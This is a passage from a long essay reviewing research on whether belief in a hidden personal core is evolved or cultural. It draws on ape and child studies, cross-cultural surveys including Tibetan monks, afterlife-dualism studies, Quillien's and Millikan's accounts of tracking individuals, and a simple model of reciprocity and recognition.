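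Phillips, Shankar and Santos tried to match Keil's stories more closely in *Essentialism in the absence of language?* (2010). They put the outside of one fruit over another, or removed a shell to reveal a different fruit inside, and again pretended to put a piece in the box. Monkeys searched longer when the piece they found didn't match the innermost fruit they had seen. But Cacchione, Hrubesch and colleagues object in *Are apes essentialists?* (2016) that a monkey may see an apple under a coconut shell as an apple behind something rather than an apple that now looks like a coconut. If so, the monkey only has to remember where the apple is.

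Cacchione and colleagues first tested 14 apes (6 bonobos, 5 orangutans and 3 chimpanzees). An ape watched the experimenter put a slice of banana into a box, sometimes after dyeing it orange. The ape then found either banana or carrot and had 20 seconds to look for more. In the crucial case, the ape saw dyed banana go in but found carrot of the same colour, so an ape that cared only about colour should have had no reason to keep looking. The apes searched longer after finding carrot than after finding banana, whether or not the banana had been dyed, and a change of colour alone did not reliably affect how long they searched.

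This result has some weaknesses. The dye didn't change the banana's texture, so the apes could have used texture to identify the food, as Cacchione and colleagues acknowledge. Almost all the apes also preferred banana to carrot, and might have kept looking because they were disappointed. To check for this, the researchers ran trials in which a carrot went in and the ape found a carrot. The apes did not search reliably longer in these trials than when a banana went in and they found a banana. But they also did not search for reliably less time than when a banana went in and they found a carrot, which weakens the conclusion that they were looking for a missing banana. This second comparison involved few animals, so it may have missed a real difference.

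The second experiment used a more thorough disguise. In front of 31 apes, the experimenter wrapped slices of banana and carrot in the same kind of peel and painted their tops the same colour. Apes that kept track of which was which should have chosen the banana. The group as a whole did no better than chance, although the bonobos did better than chance.

Cacchione and colleagues thought the task might overload the apes' memory or not be worth the effort. When they replaced the carrot with a ball of paper, so that there was only one food to remember, the apes reliably chose the banana. They also chose it when the slices were 3 centimetres thick instead of 8 millimetres. A final experiment with 27 apes showed that practice alone didn't explain their success, because the same animals still succeeded with thick slices and failed with thin ones.

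Lurz, Krachun and colleagues suggest in *Evidence of psychological essentialism in a symbol-trained bonobo (Pan paniscus)* that the apes might have remembered the banana's location. The failures with thin slices are some evidence against this, since the location was just as informative there, but apes may not bother to remember where a thin slice is. Lurz and colleagues changed the procedure to rule out memory for location when they tested Kanzi, a bonobo who understands some spoken English and communicates with symbols. Kanzi could pick out the real banana when both items looked like carrots, and a control test indicated that he wasn't using remaining differences in appearance.

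Kanzi's training makes it hard to say what other bonobos could do. Berio and Moore (2023) argue that researchers can still learn something about a trait's origins from apes raised among humans, if they interpret the results cautiously. Kanzi's success shows that a bonobo brain can do this, but perhaps only with the help of symbols. Povinelli (2020), in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, is more pessimistic, arguing that comparative psychologists are stuck on whether other animals engage in higher-order thinking at all.

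Even if we accept the ape results, they show less than the word "essentialist" suggests. An ape that picks the right slice has kept track of an individual piece of food, or has remembered that there is banana under the peel. It could do either without thinking that bananas have some unknown inner nature that makes them bananas.

Human infants are not obviously better at this. Cacchione, Abbaspour and Rakoczy (2020), in *Object Individuation in the Absence of Kind-specific Surface Features*, gave the easiest version of the choice task to children of 14, 18, 23 and 36 months. Only the 36-month-olds reliably followed the food they preferred. Cacchione and colleagues take this to mean that essentialism begins early but that harder tasks also need memory and self-control, which develop slowly. The results could also mean that the 14-month-olds in the bunny study had learned how one type of toy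 works, and that the more general ability comes later.

### Does essentialism begin with sorting things into kinds?

Rakoczy and Cacchione think these studies show where essentialism comes from. In their 2014 commentary, *The developmental and evolutionary origins of psychological essentialism lie in sortal object individuation*, they argue that anyone who tracks an object as a banana or a dog must already distinguish the changes that matter to its identity from those that don't. This ability would be useful to many animals, since fruit changes colour as it ripens and companions look different as they grow and age. They propose that this general ability came first, followed by more specific ideas about which properties matter for which kinds of thing, and later still by a broader habit of explaining things by their inherent features.

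The proposal explains why infants and apes would show part of the adult pattern but not the rest. It also implies that the starting point is very old. Rakoczy and Cacchione cite studies suggesting that dogs and young chicks may individuate objects by kind too. But the more widespread the ability is, the less it seems to involve essences. Cognition and Culture's *Essentialist animals?* describes neurons in mice that fire whenever the mouse sees a nest, whatever its shape or material, and suggests that concepts like this may be precursors of essentialism. A mouse could have such a concept, though, just by recognizing what it can sleep in.

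Rakoczy and Cacchione admit that whether sortal individuation is an early form of essentialism or a mere precursor may be largely a matter of terminology. The distinction matters here, though, because adults also believe that an essence causes a thing's visible features. Rakoczy and Cacchione say little is known about how that part of the belief develops or evolves.

Children also seem able to think about kinds without thinking about essences. In *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, Noyes and Keil (2020) told 240 American children aged 4 to 9 about an invented social group, using general statements of the form "Boys like blue". Some children heard about biological properties and others about cultural ones. Children of all ages thought the properties were more than accidental, but the 4- and 5-year-olds explained them by how members of the group had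 been brought up. Older children gave essentialist explanations for biological properties and social ones for cultural properties. If sorting things into kinds led naturally to a belief in essences, the youngest children should have been the most likely to explain the properties by essences. Rakoczy and Cacchione could reply that their proposal is about objects and animals, and that groups of people are a special case, but belief in a personal core is also about people.

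The largest gap in the proposal is between kinds and individuals. Monkeys certainly seem to recognize one another. In *Rhesus Monkeys See Who They Hear*, young male rhesus monkeys raised in large social groups matched the voices of monkeys they knew to the right faces. An ability like this may matter a great deal for cooperation, and it is closer than telling bananas from carrots to how we recognize a friend. But to match a face to a voice, a monkey only has to remember how a particular animal looks and sounds, and it can do so without any belief about what makes that animal the one it is.

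## Do people everywhere think this way, and is the core a soul?

If belief in a core is part of evolved human nature, we should find it in places where nobody teaches it, and perhaps even where religious teachers deny it. Most of the adults described so far were Americans answering questions online, and many Americans grow up hearing about souls. Researchers have since questioned people in a few dozen other countries, but not always about the same belief. Some asked whether a person's deepest self is good, others whether it stays the same, and others whether a mind can outlast its body.

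### One set of results, two readings

In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues gave the true-self task from the 2014 study to people in the United States, Singapore, Colombia and Russia. Psychologists describe the last three cultures as interdependent, meaning people there tend to think of themselves in terms of their relationships. To check this, the researchers asked everyone to complete twenty sentences beginning "I am". The Americans gave the most independent answers and the Russians the most interdependent.

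In all four countries, participants attributed more moral improvements than moral declines to the true self. The gap did not differ significantly between countries, and De Freitas and colleagues conclude that belief in a good true self is "strikingly consistent" across cultures.

Collier cites the same study as evidence that cultures differ, saying that Colombians and Singaporeans were 40 per cent less likely than Americans to explain the changes by a hidden self. De Freitas and colleagues did find a difference, but a smaller one, in an unplanned analysis of the improvements alone. Out of four improvements, Americans attributed an average of 2.51 to the true self, Russians 2.15, Singaporeans 1.77 and Colombians 1.68. The Colombian average was about a third lower than the American one, and the Singaporean average about 30 per cent lower.

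These readings are compatible. The gap between improvements and declines tells us whether people think the true self is good, while the averages tell us how readily they explain a change by a true self at all. For the question of whether people everywhere believe in a core, the averages matter more, and on that measure the Americans stand out. (They stand out less on a nine-point rating of how far each improved person was being true to his deepest self, where they averaged 6.65 and the other groups about 6.)

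Culture may not be the reason. The Americans were online workers with an average age of 36, whereas the other groups came from universities and had average ages between 21 and 25. The researchers excluded 68 of the 170 Singaporeans for failing an attention check. As in the original study, the answer options defined the true self for participants.

In Cognition and Culture's discussion of the true self, one contributor objects that many anthropologists find the contrast between independent and interdependent cultures too vague to be worth discussing. Nina Strohminger replies that she and her co-authors claim only that the idea is robust across several cultures. That seems fair, although none of the four samples came from a small-scale society, such as a community of hunter-gatherers or herders.

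The belief also varies little with how people feel about humanity. In another study, De Freitas and colleagues measured misanthropy in 280 Americans and found that the more misanthropic were more likely to predict that a reformed man would go back to his bad behaviour. Yet even the most misanthropic, about forty people, thought a man who had improved was being truer to his deepest self than one who had got worse (5.92 against 4.10 on the nine-point scale). So people don't seem to believe in a good true self just because they expect others to behave well.

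Comparisons involving Japan give mixed results. In *Cultural Differences in Perceived Coherence of the Self and In-group*, Tsukamoto, Holland and colleagues (2015) found that Japanese participants were less inclined than Australians to attribute a fixed essence to the self. This difference did not appear in how the two groups saw their own nations, which suggests that the Japanese participants weren't just avoiding strong statements.

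Kashima, Kashima and colleagues (2005), in *Culture, essentialism, and agency*, surveyed 882 students in eight countries and territories, including Japan, Korea and Hong Kong. Each student rated how far one kind of thing (a person, a family, a group of friends or a society) has basic characteristics that nobody can change. Students rated individual persons as the hardest to change, and this pattern did not vary reliably between cultures. But the differences between the four kinds were small, with averages of 3.5 for persons and 3.2 for societies on a five-point scale, and they were clear only among women. Across all four kinds, Japan had the highest average and Belgium the lowest, so the results don't fit a simple contrast between East and West. Thinking that people's characters are hard to change also falls well short of thinking that they have an unchanging core.

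### A life story instead of a core

In Canada, Michael Chandler and colleagues asked young people to explain how someone stays the same person. According to Collier, they used stories about characters who change a great deal, such as Scrooge in *A Christmas Carol* and Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*, and asked whether the character was still the same person at the end, and why. Then they asked the young people about changes in their own lives.

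Most participants from the cultural mainstream said that something underneath the changes had stayed the same. Fewer than 20 per cent of the indigenous First Nations participants said this. More than 80 per cent told a story connecting the earlier person to the later one. For instance, someone might say that Scrooge is the same man because the ghosts' visits made him see what he had become, which led him to change his ways. Such a story can be true even if nothing in Scrooge stayed the same.

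Both groups typically believed that they had remained the same people, but they explained this differently. Most of the First Nations participants expressed a belief in continuity without appealing to a core, which is some of the best evidence that the first belief doesn't depend on the second. The evidence isn't conclusive, because asking someone why Scrooge is the same man shows what they consider a good explanation, and a young person who answers with a story might still agree that Scrooge has a core if asked directly.

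Thinking in life stories isn't peculiar to First Nations communities either. Between 15 and 20 per cent of the mainstream participants also answered this way, and Collier cites research in which adolescents who had been through more change put more connecting links into their life stories. But belief in continuity probably doesn't come from stories. Three-year-olds asked about the recent past tend to list events, and the ability to organize a life into a story usually emerges in adolescence, long after children start keeping track of individuals. Anyone telling a story about how Scrooge changed also already assumes that he is the same man throughout.

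Collier reports that in the same research, 80 per cent of young adults in First Nations groups with a high risk of suicide could not explain how they remained the same person over time, either by a core or by a story. Chandler and colleagues connect this with colonization, which destroyed many of the traditions that such stories draw on. They think the loss helps to explain the suicides, though despair could also make it harder to see one's life as a connected whole. Either way, these young adults may still have believed that they remained the same person, even though they could not explain how.

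### People whose religion denies the self

Buddhism is a harder test because its teachers explicitly deny that a lasting self exists. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues questioned 520 people: Americans, Hindus from around Varanasi in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, and Tibetan monks and nuns. Collier describes the study as comparing Americans with Tibetans, which leaves out one of its most useful results.

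Participants rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), whether each of us has a self in the form of "some essential core" that never changes from birth to death, and whether their own core self would be just the same a year later. Few researchers have asked about an unchanging core so directly. Participants also rated how similar they would be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). In a larger survey, people rated how much they feared the destruction of the self in death. Thirty Buddhist scholars answered some of the questions as they thought a good Buddhist should.

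| Group | Belief in a core (1–7) | Sameness in future (0–100) | Fear of the self's destruction (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 5.45 | 78.7 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (nonreligious) |
| Hindus in India | 5.38 | 56.8 | 3.27 |
| Lay Tibetans | 3.11 | 49.0 | 3.04 |
| Bhutanese | 2.99 | 52.1 | 3.63 |
| Tibetan monks and nuns | 1.71 | 6.1 | 5.74 |
| Scholars' ideal Buddhist | 1.53 | not asked | 2.23 |

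The Hindus believed in a core about as strongly as the Americans did, so the belief isn't just Western. They also expected to change much more than the Americans expected to, which fits the Hindu teaching that a person's traits change while the *ātman*, or soul, does not. So people can believe in an unchanging core without thinking that character stays fixed.

Both groups of lay Buddhists scored below the midpoint of 4, so on average they disagreed that they had a core. The monks and nuns, who have studied the doctrine most, disagreed almost as strongly as the scholars thought they should. Religious teaching seems to strongly affect what people say about a core, though we can't be sure of that without an experiment.

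All the monks gave a score of zero for five years ahead, meaning that they expected to be completely different by then. But the question was about personality, beliefs, goals and the like, so their answers mainly concern similarity, not numerical identity.

Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. In a partly overlapping sample, participants ticked thoughts that helped them cope with death, including "There is no self that stays the same across time anyway". As expected, 95 per cent of the monks and nuns ticked it. But so did 67 per cent of the Hindus, even though Hindus had agreed on average that a core self stays exactly the same. Perhaps they understood "self" differently in the two questions, or ticked anything that sounded comforting. The large differences between groups probably deserve more weight than the exact scores.

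### Why were the monks afraid?

Buddhist philosophers argue that we fear death because we suffer from the illusion of a lasting self, so someone who gives up the illusion should have less to fear. Nichols and colleagues therefore expected the monks and nuns to be the least afraid. Instead, on questions such as whether death frightened them "because of the loss and destruction of the self", they averaged 5.74, more than two points above any other group. Their overall fear of death, which included worries about family and about punishment after death, was similar to that of most other groups.

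A second test gave a similar result. Participants imagined that they had six months to live and owned the only dose of a medicine that would give them six months more. They could keep it or give it to a stranger with the same disease. Among the monks and nuns, 72 per cent said they would keep it even if it would give the stranger more than five extra years. The figure was 34 per cent for Hindus, 31 per cent for nonreligious Americans and 26 per cent for American Christians.

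Nichols and colleagues doubt that the monks and nuns were insincere about the doctrine, which is central to their religion. They suggest that memory also leads people to believe in a lasting self. When you remember your first kiss, it seems to have happened to you, however much you have changed since. Even Tibetan religious autobiographies, by people who officially deny the self, have this quality. In *The Life of Milarepa*, the author describes finding his mother's bones and being overcome with grief, and he sounds like he is describing his own past.

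This would explain why the monks and nuns still feared death, but not why they feared it more than others did. Nichols and colleagues propose that the doctrine may reduce the belief that one's self passes from one life to the next without weakening the sense of being one person within this life. Death would then threaten the only self the monks and nuns still believed in, whereas Christians and Hindus expect theirs to survive. But nonreligious Americans have even less reason to expect to survive death, and they averaged only 3.33. So something else about the monks and nuns, or about how they understood the questions, may be responsible.

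Buddhist philosophers have their own explanation. They distinguish doctrinal belief in a self, which a person can argue herself out of, from an innate "self-grasping" that only prolonged meditation can remove. None of the participants were long-term meditators, so the study didn't test whether meditation removes self-grasping.

Collier takes the monks' fear to show that belief in lasting selves is natural and almost impossible to give up. If it does, it shows this only about belief in continuity. To fear being destroyed, a monk only has to think that he exists now and one day won't, not that anything inside him has stayed the same since childhood.

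### Do we think we are souls?

Christians and Hindus both have a word for a hidden part of a person that lasts. One might suppose that the core people believe in is the soul, and that people who deny having souls still half believe in them. The psychologist Paul Bloom has argued that humans are intuitive dualists, who naturally think of the mind as separate from the body. He writes that we don't feel that we are bodies but "feel as if we occupy them" (quoted in Watson-Jones et al., 2016, *Does the Body Survive Death?*).

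*Consciousness isn't "hard"* describes intuitive dualism as a tacit bias that people are often unaware of having. This bias differs from the philosophical doctrine that minds and bodies are distinct, so a neuroscientist who is certain that the mind depends entirely on the brain could still be an intuitive dualist.

In 2002, Jesse Bering asked adults which of a dead person's mental and bodily states would continue. Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues report in *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?* that over half of the adults who said there was no afterlife still judged that emotions and knowledge would continue after death. These people seem to have contradicted themselves.

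Bering's explanation is that we can't imagine having no mind. You know what it is like not to be hungry, so you can easily imagine a dead man without hunger. But you have never experienced having no thoughts or feelings, and trying to imagine it is itself thinking. So when people imagine a dead man's mind, they tend to assume he still has some thoughts and feelings.

On this account, belief in surviving minds could be a side effect of how imagination works. Bering added in 2006 that it may also have been useful. Once our ancestors had language, anyone who saw a theft could tell people who hadn't been there, and a bad reputation became very damaging. People who thought the dead were watching would have behaved better when they believed no living person could see them, and so would have been caught less often. Natural selection could then have favoured a readiness to believe in such watchers.

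Even if Bering is right, his account doesn't explain belief in a core. People can believe that a dead grandfather sees and judges theft, and perhaps punishes it, without believing that anything in him stayed the same throughout his life. The account is also mainly about how people think of the minds of the dead, and it would work just as well for someone who never thought about her own deepest self.

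### Most people say that death ends the mind

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2021), in *Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs*, tested the claim in six populations, including some non-Western societies. As in earlier work, people judged knowledge and desires more likely than bodily states to continue after death. But in every culture, most participants answered most of the time that the states would not continue at all. Barrett and colleagues conclude that our default is "intuitive materialism", the judgement that the mind stops when the body dies.

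The disagreement is partly about what counts as evidence. Earlier researchers compared the two kinds of state and took a difference between them as a sign of dualism. Suppose 5 per cent of people think that a dead woman can be hungry and 30 per cent think that she can love. The difference suggests that people who believe that something survives death tend to think it is the mind. But the other 70 per cent think she can't love, which isn't what we would expect if everyone naturally thought of minds as separable from bodies.

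Hoogeveen and colleagues asked 10,195 people in 24 countries about a woman who had died after a long, close relationship with her grandson. Only 5 per cent thought she could still be hungry, and only 11 per cent thought her brain still worked. A third thought she could hear, 42 per cent thought she still knew or wanted things, and 59 per cent thought she still loved. In most countries, though, the most common response was that all six states had ended.

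The figure for love is well above the figures for knowing and wanting, though it is hard to see how she could love Bill without knowing anything. The love figure seems to support Bloom, but I think some participants may have meant what people mean at funerals when they say "she'll always love you", which can be comforting whether or not anyone believes that the dead have feelings.

The share who said that she still loved varied widely between countries, from 28 per cent in Turkey and 31 per cent in the Netherlands to 82 per cent in China and Singapore. Some of this variation may reflect who took part, since the Singaporeans were all students and many other samples came from online panels.

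### Does dualism have to be learned?

The more religious participants were, the more often they said that the woman's states continued, especially her mental states. Hoogeveen and colleagues also varied the story. In half the versions, a doctor told Bill that his grandmother was dead, and in the others, a priest said that she was with God. People who read about the priest were more likely to say that her states continued.

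Another version of *Does she still love and feel hungry?* concludes from the same data that materialism is the norm across cultures and that dualism comes from beliefs people learn from their culture. It also notes that more people said they believed in an afterlife than applied that belief to the grandmother, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if people were dualists by intuition and materialists only on reflection. The version that Hoogeveen and colleagues wrote with Altay is more cautious and says only that both ways of thinking are widespread.

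The caution seems partly right, since nobody learns dualism from one sentence about a priest. Participants must already have been able to think of the woman either as a body that had stopped working or as someone who still cared about Bill, and the story made one of these views easier to adopt. Barrett and colleagues similarly think that evolved features of the mind make dualist thinking possible without making it the default.

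Defenders of intuitive dualism have evidence from other tasks. *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology* notes that people think knowledge is among the things most likely to survive the body's death, but among the least likely to appear in a replica of the body. Both answers make sense if people think the mind doesn't always go with the body. The children who denied that a copied hamster shared the original's memories also fit this pattern, though they could have given that answer without believing in souls.

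*Are You a Closet Dualist?* uses timed association tests to look for tacit dualists, who are expected to respond faster when the word "airy" is paired with minds than with bodies. Its first three experiments found evidence of tacit dualism. This evidence is rather weak, though, because people could think of minds as airy without thinking that a mind could exist by itself.

*Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* suggests that the tendency may be deeply ingrained because the brain seems to use separate networks for thinking about minds and for processing bodies. But having two ways of thinking about a person doesn't require anyone to believe that a person has two separable parts.

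Afterlife beliefs often involve bodies. The philosopher Mitch Hodge argued in a 2008 paper, mentioned in Cognition and Culture's *Mind-Body Dualism as Applied to Supernatural Agents*, that such beliefs count against intuitive dualism. People who expect to meet their dead relatives usually picture them with faces and arms. According to Nichols and colleagues, Hindus hold that the *ātman* always lives in some physical body. Hoogeveen and colleagues report that in the South Pacific nation of Vanuatu, a religious version of the story mainly increased the number of *bodily* states that people thought would continue after death.

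Belief in a core also doesn't always go with belief in life after death. The Tibetan monks and nuns believed in life after death no less than other religious groups did, but they denied having a core. Nonreligious Americans believed in a core about as strongly as Christian Americans did, though some of them called themselves "spiritual but not religious", so a few may have believed in souls. For many people, then, the core doesn't seem to be a soul, or at least not one they expect to survive their death.

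### Would an evolved belief vary this much?

Researchers have found belief in continuity in every group they have tested with a suitable question, and it seems to survive even in people who have studied arguments against it. Belief in an unchanging core varies much more, as does belief in a mind that can leave its body.

We can't infer that the first belief evolved and the others didn't. People everywhere remember their own pasts, expect others to keep promises, and have bodies that last for decades. They could learn from this that a person continues, just as they learn that water is wet. A trait can also vary between cultures and still have evolved. Humans probably have an evolved capacity for language, but which language a child speaks depends on who raises her.

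The variation does count against the stronger claim that belief in a core develops in everyone regardless of what they are taught. A defender of that claim could reply that the lay Tibetans were reporting a doctrine and that their intuitions may differ. This is possible, because people's intuitions don't always match what they say on reflection. But the monks' fear of death doesn't support this reply, since that fear requires only continuity. An indirect test of Buddhists, such as the true-self task, would provide better evidence. De Freitas and colleagues did test Singaporeans, 44 per cent of whom are Buddhist or Taoist, but their national averages don't separate Buddhists from anyone else.

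It would also help to study people whose culture teaches neither that there is a core nor that there isn't. Americans and Hindus both live among people who believe in lasting souls, so their agreement could come from similar teaching as easily as from a shared human nature. The First Nations participants may be closer to a neutral case, and fewer than one in five of them explained persistence by a core. If this explanation came naturally to everyone, we would expect more of them to have given it.

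## What problem could belief in a hidden core have solved?

Belief in a core varies between cultures, but one way to look for an evolved basis for it is to ask what ancestors inclined to hold it could have done better than those who weren't. Quillien (2018), in *Psychological essentialism from first principles*, asks this about essentialism in general and proposes that essentialist intuitions come from adaptations for inductive inference, meaning traits that natural selection favoured because they helped our ancestors draw conclusions about new cases from a few old ones.

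Quillien's method comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who advised working out what problem a system solves before asking how. Marr's example was a cash register. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order of the items shouldn't affect the total. A full list of such requirements defines addition, so you can know without opening the machine that it adds. Quillien tries to do the same for the mind, by listing what a mind would need to learn about the things around it and checking whether the list predicts how people think.

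### What one meeting can teach about the next

Millikan (1998), in *A common structure for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds*, uses "substance" for anything about which you can learn in one encounter what to expect in another, provided that this is no coincidence. This covers stuffs such as milk, as in ordinary English, but also cats and individual people. If you learn today that Xavier knows Greek, you can expect that he will probably still know it next week, but learning that he is asleep doesn't help you predict anything about next week. "White thing" doesn't name a substance, because there is nothing to learn about white things in general except that they are white.

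Quillien adopts the term because it covers both kinds and individuals. If you recognize the animal on a branch as a bird, you can predict that it will fly. If you recognize the person across the room as your shy friend Jack, you can predict that he won't start the conversation.

We need to store knowledge about people because most of what matters about them is hidden most of the time. In *On Clear and Confused Ideas*, Millikan (2000) points out that if Xavier spoke Greek whenever you met him, you would have no need to remember that he could. But since he shows different sides of himself on different days, you also need some way to tell whether the man in front of you is the one you have knowledge about.

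Millikan answers that we collect many fallible ways of recognizing a person, and that none of them defines who the person is. You can recognize your sister by her voice, her footsteps or her handwriting. When Millikan's mother was three, her own father came home one night without his beard, and she insisted that he was Uncle Albert. She misidentified her father, but she still used the name "Uncle Albert" to mean Albert.

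### Keeping a file on Nadia

Descriptivism is the view that our concepts are lists of features, with a rule for how many have to match. Such a list would be the simplest way to store knowledge about a person, but Quillien gives two reasons why evolution is unlikely to have produced minds that work this way. The list may be wrong, since we build it from a few observations, and even a correct list goes out of date because people change. If your concept of Jack is just the list, you can't correct it, because a different list would be a different concept.

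Suppose a woman named Nadia moves in next door. When you first meet, she has long black hair and a limp, and she lends you a ladder. A month later you see a woman with short hair and no limp. She is a poor match for your list of Nadia's traits, but you recognize her voice and saw her come out of Nadia's door. You conclude that Nadia has had a haircut and that her ankle has healed. You replace the entries for her hair and limp but keep the one for generosity, because neither change gives you a reason to doubt it.

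Your idea of Nadia is more like an open file than a list. The file is still about her however much you change its contents, and on Quillien's account every entry should be replaceable. The extreme case is the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its parts one at a time until none of the originals is left. As long as the changes are gradual, most of what you know about the ship today will be true of it tomorrow, so it is still worth keeping a single file on it. A good file also includes some estimate of how well you know its subject, because one rude remark from Nadia should change your opinion of her more after two meetings than after two hundred.

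At your third meeting, Nadia refuses to lend you her drill. Knowing why would be more useful than just recording that she lends ladders and not drills. Perhaps she was never generous and just wanted the ladder out of her hallway, or perhaps she is annoyed that you returned it late. Both explanations fit what you have seen, but an apology should help only if she is annoyed. You apologize, and at the fourth meeting she lends you the drill. You now believe she is willing to lend to people who take care of her things. You have never observed that willingness, but you can use it to predict what she would say if you asked for her bicycle.

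Looking for unseen causes is the other main part of the design. A mind that represents causes can make predictions that it couldn't make from correlations alone. For instance, if you know that wings cause flight, and not the other way round, you can predict that a bird won't be able to fly after someone cuts its wings. Quillien explains the children's answers about Keil's raccoon in the same way. The child knows that a person changed the animal's appearance, so the new appearance isn't evidence that anything deeper has changed.

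The hidden causes worth looking for depend on the kind of thing. Children who say that a painted raccoon is still a raccoon accept that a coffeepot can become a birdfeeder. They are right, because nothing hidden inside a birdfeeder makes it one. Quillien therefore expects the mind to have specialized knowledge, innate or learned, about different sorts of things.

Suppose twenty years pass. Nadia's hair is white, her husband has died, and she stopped lending things after a builder cheated her. You overwrite the entry about lending too. Nothing you recorded at the first meeting is still in the file, but you have no doubt that the file describes one woman, because you have followed her from each meeting to the next.

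### Does the file need an essence in it?

Your file on Nadia has many of the features that psychologists treat as signs of essentialism. It covers more than how she looks, it leaves room for facts you haven't discovered, and hidden causes count for more in it than their visible effects. But you could keep such a file without believing that she has an essence.

Quillien gives the example of two identical forks on a table. You think of them as two things, and you could keep track of either if someone slid them around. Noticing that each fork follows a continuous path is enough to do this, so Quillien calls it baroque to suppose that you track them by believing each has its own invisible essence. People track moving items on a screen just as well when the items change colour, size or shape on the way.

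Millikan takes a similar view of persons. She thinks that Xavier today is much like Xavier yesterday because the earlier Xavier led directly to the later one, and that neither needs an essence. She accepts that some substances do have essences, including chemical ones such as gold. Papineau (2002), reviewing her work, describes this as a contrast between substances whose instances share an essence and substances that depend on a historical connection. Millikan also argues that you can have a concept of a substance without knowing what holds it together, or even that anything does, so you can use your file on Nadia without any theory of what makes her Nadia.

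So Quillien doubts that a single mental structure produces all our essentialist intuitions. Our concept of gold may well contain a placeholder for an unknown essence, while our concept of a particular fork probably doesn't. It is unclear which of these our concepts of people resemble. In a commentary on Millikan's article, Pascal Boyer describes a study in which preschoolers considered an object whose parts had all been replaced one by one. Many thought it was still the same object if it seemed to be alive, but not if it seemed to be an artifact. If we track different sorts of things in different ways, results about forks or raccoons may be a poor guide to how we think about people.

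Quillien's account also doesn't explain why people think the true self is good, but it does address the objection that essentialist beliefs are often false. Any mind that goes beyond its evidence will sometimes guess wrong, as our visual system does when it sees depth in a flat picture, but such a mind may still be the best design available.

But showing that a design would be useful doesn't show that selection produced it. Skowronski and Sedikides (2017), in *On the Evolution of the Human Self*, warn that a useful trait may come entirely from experience, or be a side effect of selection for something else. Quillien presents the account as a sketch, and most of the evidence for it is that people think in roughly the way it predicts.

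### How often must you recognize a cheat?

Even lions benefit from keeping track of individuals. In another commentary on Millikan's article, Paul Bloom notes that predators of herding animals pick out one animal and chase it until it tires. If they kept switching, they would exhaust themselves while their prey stayed fresh. People have a further reason to keep track of individuals, which is that some return favours and others don't.

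A simple model shows how much recognition this takes. Suppose two people meet repeatedly, and at each meeting each can give up an amount *c* to give the other a larger benefit *b*. After each meeting, they meet again with probability *w*. A defector never helps. A reciprocator helps strangers and people who have helped her, and refuses anyone she recognizes as a defector. But at each later meeting she recognizes her partner only with probability *q*. Otherwise she takes him for a stranger and helps.

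Two reciprocators always help each other, whether or not they remember having met, so each gains *b* − *c* at every meeting. The expected number of meetings is 1 + *w* + *w*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *w*). Each can therefore expect a total of (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*).

A defector who meets a reciprocator gains *b* the first time. After that he gains *b* only when she fails to recognize him, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. He can expect *w*/(1 − *w*) later meetings, so his expected total is *b* + (1 − *q*)*bw*/(1 − *w*).

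Reciprocators can resist defectors if a lone defector among them does worse than they do:

(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b* + (1 − *q*)*bw*/(1 − *w*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* leaves *b* − *c* on the left. The right-hand side becomes *b*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *q*)*bw*, which simplifies to *b* − *wqb*. So the condition is that *c* is less than *wqb*, or

*wq* > *c*/*b*

For example, suppose help adds 3 to the recipient's payoff and takes 1 from the giver's, and *w* is 0.9, so that a pair can expect ten meetings. Then *q* must exceed 1/(3 × 0.9), or about 0.37. Two reciprocators can expect 20 each. A defector who is never recognized can expect 30. He can expect 16.5 if his partner recognizes him half the time, and only the 3 from their first meeting if she always does.

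These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones for our ancestors. The model also assumes that reciprocators are already common. A single reciprocator among defectors would do worse than they do, because she would help each of them at least once and get nothing back, so something else has to explain how reciprocity got started. If *w* were 0.3, even perfect recognition wouldn't protect reciprocators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Biological Altruism* adds that reciprocity may evolve without individual recognition in animals that deal with only one or a few others in their whole lives.

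Cooperation may not require a rule about returning favours. According to *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), it can evolve if animals are more willing to help some partners than others, perhaps because of how those partners look. But this mechanism still depends on recognizing the same partner from one encounter to the next.

### Reputation, kin and mates

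Recognizing people also lets you use what others tell you about them. In indirect reciprocity, as *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* explains, people decide whom to help by reputation instead of their own experience. A defector then gains *b* only from people who haven't heard about him. If *q* is the chance of knowing a partner's reputation, as in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*, he averages (1 − *q*)*b* per meeting, while reciprocators gain *b* − *c*. Reciprocators do better if *q* exceeds *c*/*b*, which is one third in the example above. The chance of meeting again no longer matters, because people can hear about a defector before they meet him. But hearing that Nadia's brother steals helps you only if you can tell which man at the market is her brother.

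Kinship gives a less straightforward reason to track individuals. The usual rule in evolutionary biology is that selection favours helping a relative when the benefit multiplied by the degree of relatedness exceeds the cost. Full sisters have a relatedness of one half, so the same benefit of 3 counts as 1.5, against a cost of 1. If a third of your help goes to strangers you have mistaken for your sister, the average relatedness falls to one third and the benefit no longer exceeds the cost. Still, an animal can often help its relatives without recognizing any of them. A bird that feeds whatever is in its nest will usually feed its own chicks, though a cuckoo can take advantage of this.

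Recognition matters more when relatives or mates can get mixed up with others. Bloom gives the example of a newly hatched duckling, which follows the first moving object it sees, usually its mother. Another duck that looked just like her would be no substitute. Mates that raise young together for years but separate each day to find food also have to find each other again.

### Painted wasps and screaming monkeys

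Some other social animals also recognize individuals, as we would expect if doing so is so useful. Elizabeth Tibbetts (2002) studied a species of paper wasp whose yellow markings vary from one wasp to another. A wasp's rank in the colony affects how much it works, eats and reproduces, so wasps benefit from telling each other apart. Tibbetts painted some wasps to change their markings, and painted others without changing the pattern. Nestmates were more aggressive towards the wasps with altered markings, but became less so as the new markings grew familiar.

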